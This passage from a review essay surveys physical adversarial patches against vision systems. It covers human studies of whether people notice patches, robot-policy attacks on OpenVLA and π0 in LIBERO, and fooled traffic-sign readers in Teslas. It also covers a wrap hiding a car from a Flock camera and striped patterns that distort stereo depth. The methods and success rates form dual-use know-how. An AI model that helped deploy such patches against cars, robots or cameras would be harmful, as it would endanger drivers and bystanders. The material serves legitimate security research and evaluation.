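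Software is a poor substitute for these raters. LPIPS, a common measure of how similar two pictures look, had a rank correlation of 0.11 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both put the pictures in the same order. The best existing measure reached 0.46. A network that Li and colleagues trained on the ratings reached 0.75 on simulated pictures, but only 0.43 on 504 real photographs.

The user studies in attack papers are smaller, and their questions differ. Hu and colleagues showed 24 people three of their own patches and 12 older ones, and asked them to mark the ones that looked natural. In the examples they print, two dog patches got votes from 67% and 75% of participants, compared with 8% for the 2019 patch and 50% for another conspicuous design. A second group of 24 saw six generated patches and six real pictures. All of them voted for one real photograph of a dog, and 62.5%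 voted for one of the generated patches.

*Patch of Invisibility* (2023) had 40 people rate nine patches for naturalness from 1 to 7 and converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 100%. One patch scored exactly 0% and another 100%, which suggests that the scale runs from the worst patch in the set to the best. If so, a patch could score 100% without looking like a real photograph. In *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), participants first saw examples of what the researchers meant by a natural patch, then chose the more natural of two patches, one from the paper's diffusion method and one from Hu's. Because participants had to pick one, a patch could win even if both looked odd.

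Looking natural can disqualify a patch as a disguised attack, because a picture that people also read as a stop sign is a counterfeit sign. In DiffSign's user study, 68% of participants recognized pictures from NDD, an earlier diffusion attack, as ordinary traffic signs.

*IAP* (2025), which chooses a patch's position and colours with human perception in mind, gives the clearest result on whether people can see a pattern at all. Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning compared 20 pairs of attacked and clean pictures. For each pair, they could answer that the left, the right, both or neither had been attacked. They identified the attacked picture in 4.2% of cases (about 12 of 280), compared with 94.5% for an older patch attack. They knew what to look for and had the original beside it, so a casual viewer would be even less likely to notice. The test used image files, so it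 doesn't show whether such faint patches would survive printing.

Ratings are harder to interpret for conspicuous patches. Someone asked how natural a picture looks is already searching for faults, unlike a guard watching a row of screens, so ratings may exaggerate how much people would notice. They can also understate it. Hu's participants judged the patches as separate pictures, and a blurry dog that looks natural on its own might look stranger on a person's chest.

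### What drivers notice and do

Studies of driving come closer to measuring whether people would act on what they notice. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle*, tested a road patch that makes a car steer out of its lane. The standard version is 5.4 metres wide and 36 metres long, with a pattern that looks like dirt. They told 100 people with driving experience that the survey was about road surfaces and didn't mention attacks. The participants imagined that the car was steering itself, looked at pictures taken closer and closer to the patch, and said at each one whether they would take over.

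Even for the most conspicuous pattern, fewer than 25% of drivers would have taken over before the attack began to work. Fewer than 20% would have done so at least 2.5 seconds before it succeeded, when a typical driver could still prevent it. For the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15% would have taken over that early. The figure was similar for a plain patch, so those few drivers were probably reacting to the patch and not to the dirt. But Sato and colleagues had excluded anyone who wanted to take over on the empty road, which left people inclined to trust the system. On the other hand, asking about every picture prompts people to consider taking over.

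Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, showed people a video of about 11 seconds and then asked an open question about what had happened. Of 57 people who watched a simulated car overshoot an altered stop sign, only three mentioned that someone had tampered with the sign. Participants could evidently see the difference in still pictures earlier in the survey, where they rated the altered sign as less clearly a stop sign than the normal one. Some may have noticed the tampering in the video but not thought it worth writing down, and others may have missed it because the sign was small. Among 43 people who watched a car swerve on a dirty road patch, 24 mentioned the condition of the road, and several took the patch for ice.

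In *Avara*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put 89 participants in a self-driving car in virtual reality and told them the study was about the car's usability. The car stopped at a normal stop sign and a dirty one, then ignored an altered one. At the altered sign, 37 participants (42%) took control of the car. After a lesson on such attacks, 57 (64%) did so on a second drive.

The 42% is the best available figure for drivers acting without a warning, but it is probably too high for a real road. There was no other traffic, and the researchers brightened the scene and cut the car's speed from 45 to 30 miles per hour after participants in a pilot study struggled to make out the altered pattern. Some drivers may also have reacted to the car's failure to brake instead of the sign's appearance, and one took over at every intersection out of distrust. The paper also reports separate rates of 52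 to 81% for four of the five kinds of attack, which are hard to reconcile with 42% overall.

Two of these studies measured noticing or acting without telling participants about an attack or asking them about the sign itself, but participants in both knew they were in an experiment and had to supervise a car. None of the studies tested guards, shoppers or pedestrians going about their day, so there is little basis for predicting how long a patterned shirt or an altered sign would go unreported.

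A driver who notices an attacked sign may still trust the car to read it. Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, had 230 people judge 88 pictures of road signs, some attacked with faint noise or a visible pattern. For each picture, participants rated how strongly they agreed that it showed a certain sign, and that current AI would classify it as that sign. They trusted the AI less than themselves, but still overestimated how well it could read the attacked signs.

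## Trials in simulators and with robots

Whether a driver ever needs to take over depends on what the car does after its software misreads the road. Tests on single images can't show this, because the next picture is the same whether the last answer was right or wrong. In a closed-loop trial, each answer affects what the system sees next. At step $t$, the system turns its camera image $x_t$ into an action $a_t$, which changes the state $s_t$ of the car or robot and its surroundings:

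$$a_t=f(x_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=\mathcal{T}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $f$ is the model and $\mathcal{T}$ stands for the physics. The camera then takes the image $x_{t+1}$ from the new state.

Some errors disappear in this loop, while others grow. A car at 54 km/h that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 37.5 metres to stop. If its detector finds a stop sign 60 metres away and its tracker retains the sign, missing it in a few later frames makes no difference. But a car at 72 km/h that points one degree to the side drifts by about 35 cm every second. With 90 cm to spare on each side of its lane, it crosses the line in under three seconds unless the model corrects the steering in a later frame. The drift also gives the camera an unusual view of the road, and the model may have had little training on such views.

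### Stop signs with tracking and planning

Eykholt and colleagues counted how often their stop-sign attacks succeeded in separate video frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined whether attacks that hide stop signs and other objects affect the behaviour of the whole car. The study covered three published attacks and four detectors. It included object tracking, planning, control and the driving scenario, which image tests leave out, and measured outcomes such as collisions instead of missed detections. It found that limitations in the design of the earlier attacks kept them from strongly affecting the car's behaviour.

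The study's redesigned attack, SysAdv, takes the rest of the driving system into account, which changes what the attacker should optimize. Optimizing the average over all frames gives equal weight to hiding the sign at 5 metres and at 50, but the car decides whether to start braking while the sign is still far away.

### Simulated and rebuilt scenes

Nesti and colleagues tested patches against 2D semantic segmentation of road scenes, both in the real world and in the CARLA simulator, which they also used to make patches for particular scenes. According to the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), patches trained with EOT were more robust than ordinary ones in both settings, but segmentation models were harder to corrupt than classifiers or detectors. A later survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), adds that the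 attack was much weaker in the real world than in simulation. One plausible reason segmentation models are harder to corrupt is that a patch has to change labels far from itself to do much damage.

A simulator lets the researcher move the camera freely, but the streets it shows aren't real. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, note that benchmarks made from real photographs, such as REAP, which covers patches on traffic signs, record each scene from only one position and in one light. Their method uses photographs taken from many sides to rebuild a real scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs, which a program can draw from any new viewpoint. To add a patch, the program recolours the blobs on the target's surface and adds new ones, which it holds close to that surface so that the pattern doesn't float in front of it.

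To check the method, Yuan and Zhang printed targeted patches, attached them to seven objects, including three road signs and a laptop, and took about 300 photographs of each scene. They rendered the reconstructed scene from the same camera positions. For comparison, they tried the usual 2D test, which warps the patch and pastes it onto the picture. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, against a vision transformer.

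| Distance and angle | Real photographs | Rebuilt scene | Flat paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, below 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 m, 15 to 45° | 30.2 | 31.7 | 57.7 |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1 to 3 m, below 15° | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| 1 to 3 m, 15 to 45° | 49.0 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
| 1 to 3 m, over 45° | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Over 3 m, below 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
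| Over 3 m, 15 to 45° | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |
| All | 45.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 |

The flat test predicted 60% success in close views from the side, where the patches almost never worked. Its average over all views was off by only 6 points because it overestimated success in some positions and underestimated it in others. Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% consistency between the rebuilt scenes and the real photographs, but that figure compares only the overall averages, which can hide similar errors. Beyond 3 metres, the rebuilt scenes overstated success by 15 to 17 points and were less accurate than the flat test. In the photographs, success was highest at 1 to 3 metres and over 45°, so a steep angle doesn't always defeat a patch, though the groups being compared probably contain different mixtures of objects.

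Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 street scenes, recorded by Waymo's cars, that contained traffic signs. They drew 2,457 views of each scene. For attacks that hide a sign or cause any wrong label, they subtracted the failures that occurred without a patch. Most attacks worked well only near the view the attacker had designed the patch for. In the street scenes the effect was lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. Most signs seen from a car are more than 3 metres away, so these results probably fall in the range where the check was least reassuring.

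In the rebuilt scenes, patches made without EOT worked in almost no view except the original one. Random changes of position, size and perspective provided most of EOT's benefit, while random blur and noise alone provided almost none. The penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt changes made little difference, but this was a weak test of the colour penalty because the program copies the digital pattern into the scene without printing it.

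These scenes provide better images than a flat test, but they do not form a closed loop, because the camera follows a preset path regardless of the detector's output.

### Patches against instruction-following robots

Closed-loop trials are more common in robotics, where a failed run in a simulator does little harm. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements. Researchers call such a model the robot's policy. OpenVLA, a widely tested example, outputs seven numbers at each step, three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it.

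Most trials use LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tasks for a robot arm. The Spatial, Object and Goal groups contain shorter tasks, and the Long group contains tasks with several stages. A trial succeeds if the robot finishes the task within a set number of steps. The averages below give the four groups equal weight.

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) attacks the encoders, the parts of the policy that turn images and words into lists of numbers. The patch changes the numbers for the image as much as possible. It also changes how closely each part of the image matches each word of the instruction. The attacker needs the encoders' weights but not the rest of the policy. The patch covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or 5%. Xu and colleagues ran each task 50 times and repeated the experiment with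 three random seeds. The table gives average task success in percent.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.7 | 53.3 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2 | 85.7 | 35.2 |
| π0 | 85.4 | 80.6 | 53.9 |

Random noise alone lowered OpenVLA's score by 21 points. The other two policies also receive images from a camera on the robot's wrist, which may explain part of their resistance, although they differ from OpenVLA in other ways. In their trials, each camera got its own patch. A single printed patch would look different in the two cameras' images, and its appearance in the wrist camera's image would change as the arm moved.

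The patches for all three policies look somewhat like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoders have learned to rely too heavily on the arm, which appears in almost every training picture.

### After the patch is gone

A patch can do lasting damage by moving the robot into a bad position. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured this separately from the patch's immediate effect. They used Xu's attack on OpenVLA-OFT, which plans eight steps at a time. With the patch always in view, success fell from 91% to 9% on the Long tasks and from 94% to 20% on the Goal tasks. With a random patch, success was 80% on the Long tasks and 95% on the Goal tasks.

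Wu and colleagues then saved the simulation at different points during the attack, removed the patch and let the same policy continue for its remaining steps. LIBERO's ordinary saved state left out some values, such as the gripper's internal command, so a resumed run could differ from the original. They added the missing values and checked that a resumed run repeated exactly the same actions.

They also tested whether any error of the same size would do as much harm. In two control conditions, they added errors to the robot's actions as large as those the patch caused. One used a new random direction each time, and the other kept a single direction throughout. The table gives the percentage of runs that still finished the task. "Onset" is the point at which the patch begins to change the actions clearly more than random patches do.

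| Tasks and time of removal | Adversarial patch | Errors in one direction | Errors in random directions | Random patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, at onset | 77.9 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 94.8 | 100 |
| Long, 2 seconds later | 36.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 95.7 | 100 |
| Goal, at onset | 96.8 | 100 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Goal, 2 seconds later | 39.3 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 100 |

Two seconds of attack therefore did much more harm than equally large errors of other kinds. Wu and colleagues don't identify the reason. Perhaps a random direction spreads the error over all seven numbers in an action, while the patch pushes the ones that matter most at that moment.

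Every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps, and no object left the workspace. The low figures therefore don't mean that the robot had made the task impossible to complete, and with more time it might have finished more runs.

### Patches that work on other policies

An attacker may not have access to the target's encoders, so Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, built patches on OpenVLA and tested them on other policies. Their patch changes the image features, draws the attention of important words in the instruction and makes the patched area resemble phrases such as "pick up" or "left". During training, they also added faint noise to each image to counteract the patch, so that it couldn't rely on fragile quirks of one model.

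Their argument for transfer assumes that the target's features are roughly a linear function of OpenVLA's. If a patch moves OpenVLA's features by $\Delta z$, it then moves the target's features by some $\Delta g$ with

$$\|\Delta g\|_2\ge\sigma_{\min}\|\Delta z\|_2-\varepsilon$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which the linear map can stretch a change and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the map doesn't explain. A linear fit explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features. That leaves a considerable $\varepsilon$, and if $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero the formula guarantees nothing. It also concerns the features rather than the robot's movements.

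Each entry in the table is the task success rate, in percent, over 400 trials. Lu and colleagues made one patch using a version of OpenVLA trained in the simulator and another using a version trained on recordings of real robots.

| Target | No patch | Patch from simulator-trained model | Patch from model trained on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all groups | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
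| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per group | 97.00 | 43.50 | 61.50 |
| π0 | 92.00 | 86.00 | 83.50 |

The paper labels the last column "physical", but these trials also ran in LIBERO. The patches transferred well to OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, but poorly to π0, which has a different design and training data. π0 lost 6 to 8.5 points, not much more than the 5 points it lost with random noise in Xu's test.

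Lu and colleagues also tested a patch against a real robot, which attempted three tasks three times each and failed every time. This suggests that the patch works, but the evidence is weak because there were only nine attempts and they give no success rate for the robot without the patch.

### A patch made from the first seconds of a task

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of a task. The attack places the patch where the policy's attention is strongest. It then optimizes the pattern to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to make the arm's smooth path curve sharply.

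They ran each LIBERO task 100 times. A patch optimized on 30 frames cut OpenVLA's average success rate to 19%, and one optimized on 10 frames cut it to 41%. The attack also worked on Hume, a policy with a different design. Patches optimized separately for Hume on 30 frames cut its success rate to about 16%.

They also score delays, which task success ignores. If the robot fails, the score is 1. If it finishes, the score is

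$$\frac{\max(0,\,T_{\text{attack}}-T_{\text{benign}})}{T_{\max}+1-T_{\text{benign}}}$$

where the $T$s are the steps taken with and without the patch and the maximum allowed. A robot that needs 170 steps instead of 120, with a limit of 220, scores 50/101, or about 0.5.

Wang and colleagues ran the best-documented trials with a real robot. They printed a patch 18 cm square, mounted it on a stiff support facing an overhead camera, and ran two tasks 50 times each with and without it. Success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success at moving a toy tiger between bowls fell from 58% to 8%. These drops are too large to blame on chance. However, they didn't test an ordinary printed picture for comparison, and random noise alone had lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 21 points in Xu's simulated trials.

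The timing is also less realistic than the description suggests. Making the patch took 47 to 53 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. At 20 steps per second, the rate in Wu's trials, the longest LIBERO task lasts 26 seconds. The patch would therefore be ready only after the task was over, though the attacker could still use it if the robot repeated the same task.

### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

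Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, use a diffusion model to gradually change an ordinary picture into a patch that still looks natural. The patch is meant to make the robot perform an action the attacker has chosen, such as freezing or moving forward. The program can follow the policy's gradients at each step. Without them, it sends 2,048 noisy variants to the policy per step and favours changes that bring the robot's action closer to the target. One patch takes 100 steps, or about 205,000 queries.

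| Policy | No patch | Ordinary picture | Patch made with gradients | Patch made with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 60.5 | 0 | 14.0 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 79.2 | 0 | 0 |

The table gives average task success on LIBERO in percent. In the same tests, π0-FAST averaged 74.0% with a patch made by Lu's method, only about 5 points below its score with the ordinary picture. This supports the view that such patches transfer poorly to this family of policies.

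Han and colleagues also counted the steps in which OpenVLA performed the action the attacker had chosen, because a task can fail without the attacker controlling the robot. OpenVLA did so in 82% of steps with the gradient patch and 67% with the query patch, compared with 25% without a patch. They used only software measures to assess how natural the patches look, and in other studies such measures agree poorly with people's ratings.

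In a trial with a physical robot, a Franka arm had to put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze when the printed patch appeared, continued when someone removed the patch, and froze again when the patch returned. Han and colleagues show only this task and don't say how many trials they ran. The quick recovery is consistent with Wu's results, because an arm that stays still doesn't move itself or anything else into a bad position.

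### A patch under the object

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) places the patch on the table beneath an object the robot has to handle. The simulator draws it as a flat 25 cm square, in the correct perspective for both the fixed camera and the wrist camera, and anything on top of it hides part of it. This simulates a real print more closely than pasting a separate patch into each image would.

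Liu and colleagues optimized the patch on FastWAM, a world action model, which learns to predict how a scene will change as well as how to act. They made the model's last internal values before its action as different as possible from those without the patch, using two measures of difference. They ran 100 trials per group of tasks. FastWAM's success rate fell from 95.5% to between 32.5% and 35.3%, but a random patch also lowered it to 62.3%. On the Spatial tasks, the optimized patches lowered success about as much as the random one, to 49% and 58% compared with 55% for the random patch.

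The transfer result is stronger. LaWAM, a policy not used to make the patch, succeeded in 99% of trials without a patch and 92.3% with a random one. The optimized patches lowered its success rate to 36.8% and 41.8%. Liu and colleagues also report that an attacker can choose which object the robot fails to handle by moving the same patch under that object.

### Access, sensors and people

The studies give their attackers very different advantages, so a lower success rate for the robot doesn't always mean a more dangerous attack.

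| Study | What the attacker needs | How the patch enters the simulated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The target's encoders | Pasted separately for each camera |
| Lu and colleagues | Full access to a related policy | Pasted at positions that avoid the objects |
| Wang and colleagues | The target's internals and the start of the task | Pasted where attention is strongest |
| Han and colleagues | The target's gradients, or about 205,000 queries | Pasted with changes of position and perspective |
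| Liu and colleagues | Full access to another policy, plus the scene's depth and object positions | Drawn on the table in both views |

The transfer tests come closest to the situation of an attacker who has only a printer and a robot made by someone else. In these tests, the attacks' effects range from near-total failure of OpenVLA-OFT to a small effect on π0. If a company builds its robot on a public model, attackers can practise on a closely related model.

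Most of the simulated trials also have clean, dependable sensors. Yuan and Zhang say their rebuilt scenes leave out weather, shadows, motion blur, LiDAR and radar, among other things. Poor sensor input could weaken a patch by degrading its pattern, or help it by making the policy less reliable. Wang's robot succeeded in only 58% and 72% of its trials without an attack, so a real robot can already be unreliable before a patch is added.

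Task success is also a poor measure of danger, because an arm that freezes and an arm that strikes someone both count as one failed task. The simulated trials also leave out the person who, in many workplaces, could stop the robot. Wu's trials give some idea of how quickly an intervention must come. Partway through an attack, a version of the policy retrained to cope with patches replaced the original. On the Long tasks, the retrained policy finished 47.4% of runs when the switch came 0.4 seconds after the attack began and 20.5% when it came after two seconds, compared with 7.7% without the switch. A person would rarely react within 0.4 seconds, but could move the arm back, remove the patch and start the task again, which the trials didn't allow.

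## Tests of commercial products and reported cases

Most of the robot policies in these trials were public, so an attacker could study the target itself or a closely related one. Carmakers keep their sign-reading software secret, so an outside researcher can usually only drive past a sign and watch the dashboard. The car may also combine its detector with tracking, maps or other checks that the researcher can't see.

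### Published attacks on cars from the showroom

The broadest test so far is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The researchers tested attacks from earlier academic papers on the sign recognition of cars from top-selling brands. Some of these attacks hide a real sign, and others make the car detect a sign that isn't there.

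The attacks succeeded 6.67% of the time overall, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced them, but some worked every time against certain functions of certain cars. If every combination of car, function and attack counts equally, at most one in 15 can have reached 100%, and that many only if the rest always failed. A researcher who tested only one car could therefore have reported that the attacks always work or that they never do.

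The study identifies the cars' memory as one potential major reason for the low average. Many commercial systems store a sign once they have detected it and keep it until the car has passed the sign's location. A hiding attack then has to succeed in every frame, whereas a fake sign has to be detected only once. If the car detects a fake sign in frame $i$ with probability $q_i$, frames are independent and one detection is enough to store a sign, the attack's chance of success over $n$ frames is

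$$P_{\text{create}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i)$$

Over 30 frames, a fake sign that the detector recognizes in 10% of them would enter the memory about 96% of the time. A pattern that hides a real sign in 90% of frames would keep it hidden for all 30 only about 4% of the time. These figures exaggerate the difference, because neighbouring frames are alike and a careful designer might require several detections before storing a sign, but hiding is still the harder task. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* concludes that, with this kind of memory, hiding a sign is at least as hard as creating one.

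Papers that report the share of frames in which a stop sign disappeared, as Eykholt's group did, therefore overstate the danger that hiding attacks pose to such a car. For attacks that create signs, the same measure can understate the danger. The study proposes measures of success that take the memory into account, and some of the results it obtained with them contradict claims in earlier papers.

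Nobody outside the companies can show that memory fully explains why the attacks failed. The researchers did not have the cars' models, so the attacks also had to transfer from other models, and patches often transfer poorly even between public models. When a car still displays an altered sign, researchers can't tell from the dashboard whether the car detected the sign once from far away and remembered it, or whether the alteration never fooled its detector.

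The low average was also measured using old attacks on new targets. An attacker who owns the same model of car can keep trying prints on it until one works. The researchers reported their findings to the manufacturers.

### Earlier demonstrations on single cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs, made without access to the target system's internals, consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. The paper described this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

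Tencent Keen Lab, a Chinese security research group, had published an attack on a different function a few months earlier, in March 2019. It studied a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware version 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The group had broken into the Autopilot computer, so it could examine how the lane detection worked in a way that an ordinary outsider could not.

Keen Lab first hid a lane marking from the car by altering it, but the changes had to be conspicuous. It then made the car detect a false lane line using only three small stickers on the road surface at an intersection. With automatic steering on, the car followed the false line towards the oncoming lane. Creating a line was easier than hiding one, which fits the later finding about signs, although lane detection works differently and the sign-memory argument doesn't apply to it directly.

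Tesla replied that the lane demonstration was not a real-world concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. Sato's survey and the virtual-reality trial give some reason to doubt that answer, since most participants who had not been warned did not choose to take over in time. Tesla said it had fixed the main software flaw behind the break-in before Keen Lab reported it.

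In February 2020, the security company McAfee published a test of a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both had Tesla's first generation of Autopilot hardware, which relied on an EyeQ3 camera system from the supplier Mobileye. The researchers began with optimized stickers and then simplified them to one short strip of black tape. The tape lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, which made the camera read the limit as 85. When the driver switched on the cruise control that adopts the detected limit, the car began to accelerate towards 85, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

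The altered 35 mph sign is weaker evidence about adversarial patterns than it first appears, because a 3 with a longer middle bar looks somewhat like an 8. Mobileye said that the sign could also mislead a person. But a person would probably doubt an 85 mph limit on a 35 mph road. Checking the reading against a map or the type of road might have caught the error without improving the vision model.

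According to McAfee, both companies welcomed the research but had no plans to fix the existing hardware. A newer Mobileye camera did not misread the same signs, and the Teslas on sale by then no longer used Mobileye's system. The attack therefore affected older cars already on the road, not the models then on sale.

### A wrapped Toyota and a Flock camera

The target in August 2026 was a surveillance product from Flock, which sells US police departments cameras that photograph passing vehicles and check their number plates against databases. The cameras can also identify a car by its make, colour, damage, roof rack or stickers, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*. A wrap that fooled the vehicle-detection software could keep the system from taking any of these steps.

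Bill Swearingen, a security professional who runs the noRecognition project, worked with the YouTube channel Donut Media to cover a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern. According to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), the project was publicly unveiled on August 7 at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. The car drove past a live Flock camera there. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, reports that the number plate was left uncovered, and that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective."

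The fuller account that followed in September is less favourable. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes Donut Media's tests with the Yaris in different states:

| State of the car | Result |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected, with over 90% confidence |
| Pattern on the body | Still detected, at some moments with no apparent effect from the pattern |
| Pattern on the body and windows | Camera did not trigger |

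According to Swearingen, the camera saves a picture only if it detects a vehicle with at least 75% confidence. If that is right, an attack that lowered the confidence to 74% would succeed completely, but slightly different light or a different angle could raise it back to the threshold. These reports include no comment from Flock and don't identify the camera's hardware or software version.

The unwrapped car served as a control and showed that the camera was working. The test had no control in which the same car's body and windows were covered in plain vinyl or an ordinary busy print. Windows help make a car recognizable, so covering them might have lowered the confidence whatever the pattern was. The successful step changed both the amount of pattern and the visibility of the windows, so the test can't show which mattered. The reports also omit the number of passes for each state. In August,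 Carscoops called the public demonstration a single test.

A test of a wrap also has to account for how often the cameras fail without it. According to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026), Roseville, California, reported that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. Reading a plate is harder than noticing a car, so that figure doesn't measure how often the cameras miss ordinary cars. But it is a reason to make dozens of passes with and without the wrap before attributing a miss to the pattern.

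Swearingen's larger claims rest on tests of other software. TechSpot reports that he has run about 31 million tests and that his patterns can defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon body cameras and Clearview AI. These results don't establish that the patterns can fool those companies' products, although Jalopnik interprets them that way, because a company may retrain an open-source model, combine it with others or add further sensors. Carscoops says that Flock's cameras also use details such as the wheels and the heat signature. The Yaris is a counterexample, since the camera detected it even though a pattern from this project covered its body.

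Beating 11 models does not mean that one pattern beats them all. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that beating a single model was "a solved problem for me", but that the search continued for a pattern that works across many models at once. This agrees with the academic evidence on transfer between models.

Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns private so that camera makers can't train against them. This is a sensible precaution if the patterns work, but it also prevents anyone else from testing the claims independently. There is also a commercial interest. A crowdfunding campaign for clothing with the patterns had a goal of $5,000 and had raised more than $40,000 when Fast Company Middle East reported on it. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) argues that there is no reason to trust adversarial clothing without serious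 testing, and raises the concern that most of it is security theatre.

Even a wrap that usually worked would be a poor way to avoid tracking. If each camera missed the car 90% of the time, independently of the others, the car would get past 20 cameras undetected only about 12% of the time. One detection would give the police an unusually good description. As Carscoops points out, the Yaris would be easy to pick out among a million cars, and its driver couldn't see through the covered windows.

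A sticker on the number plate may be more practical than a wrap. The journalist Benn Jordan showed a clear one that people can read through but that, according to Carscoops, makes software misread the characters. It attacks a later step than the wrap does, so the camera may still log the car's make and colour. Obscuring a plate is also illegal, as Cluley notes, while the legality of a patterned wrap is unsettled.

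### Stripes that disturb depth estimates

The other case from the summer of 2026 involves stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two views of the same scene. The attack does not require a pattern tuned to a particular network. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes the work, led by Sara Rampazzi with two universities in Japan.

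The cameras sit side by side, a distance $B$ apart, so an object appears at slightly different positions in the two images. If the difference is $d$ pixels and the focal length is $f$, also in pixels, the object's distance is

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

To measure $d$, the software has to find the same spot in both images. Stripes make this ambiguous because each one looks like its neighbours. For cameras 12 cm apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the correct $d$ for a striped surface 12 metres away is 10 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels and the software matches a stripe to its neighbour, it gets 15 or 5 pixels, which puts the surface at 8 or 24 metres.

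This example covers only the geometry, but it explains why the Florida team found the same weakness in conventional algorithms and AI models. Both have to match the two images, and the stripes remove the information they need to do so. A fence or another regularly spaced object can cause the same error, so Rampazzi regards it as a safety problem even without an attacker.

In the driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the vehicle behind underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small, well-placed pattern could also work. The team tested its approach in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors at the university's controlled test site. It also developed changes to both kinds of software to counter the problem.

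The university names no car model, camera or software product, and gives no success rates or distances. It says the weakness isn't limited to one manufacturer, which is plausible because all stereo cameras rely on the same geometry. But this doesn't establish that any car on sale would brake. A car may check its stereo estimate against radar or LiDAR, or against the previous second of driving, and stripes on a bumper don't change how long a radar pulse takes to return. The university's account also doesn't make clear whether the test vehicle braked by itself or only produced an estimate that would have triggered braking. A projected pattern, unlike a painted one, must also be bright enough to show up in daylight.

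### Evidence of malicious use

Researchers, security companies and a YouTube channel staged all of these cases, and none was meant to hurt anyone. People have also interfered with commercial AI systems for their own purposes, but some of the best-known cases involved no optimized pattern. In San Francisco in 2023, activists stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In China, two people got past a government tax system's face check by feeding it manipulated video through a hijacked phone camera, and then issued fake invoices worth about $77 million. MITRE, a US research organization, lists the fraud in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

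Both cases support Gilmer and colleagues' argument that attackers choose the easiest method available. The activists wanted the cars to stop and didn't care who saw the cone. The fraudsters controlled the camera's output, so they didn't need patterned glasses.

Incident records are poorly suited to finding the subtler cases. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was active shortly beforehand. Such a report can show that a car ran a stop sign, but to attribute the crash to stickers, an investigator would have to suspect them, find the sign before someone cleaned or replaced it, and show that the same software version fails on it. Witnesses may not help much, since hardly anyone in Zhang's study mentioned the tampering with the stop sign.

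Attacks on surveillance are even less likely to leave a record. If a car wrap or a shirt prevents detection, the system logs nothing, and nobody has a reason to look for the missing entry. If a car wrap fails, the only record is a picture of a car with an odd pattern.

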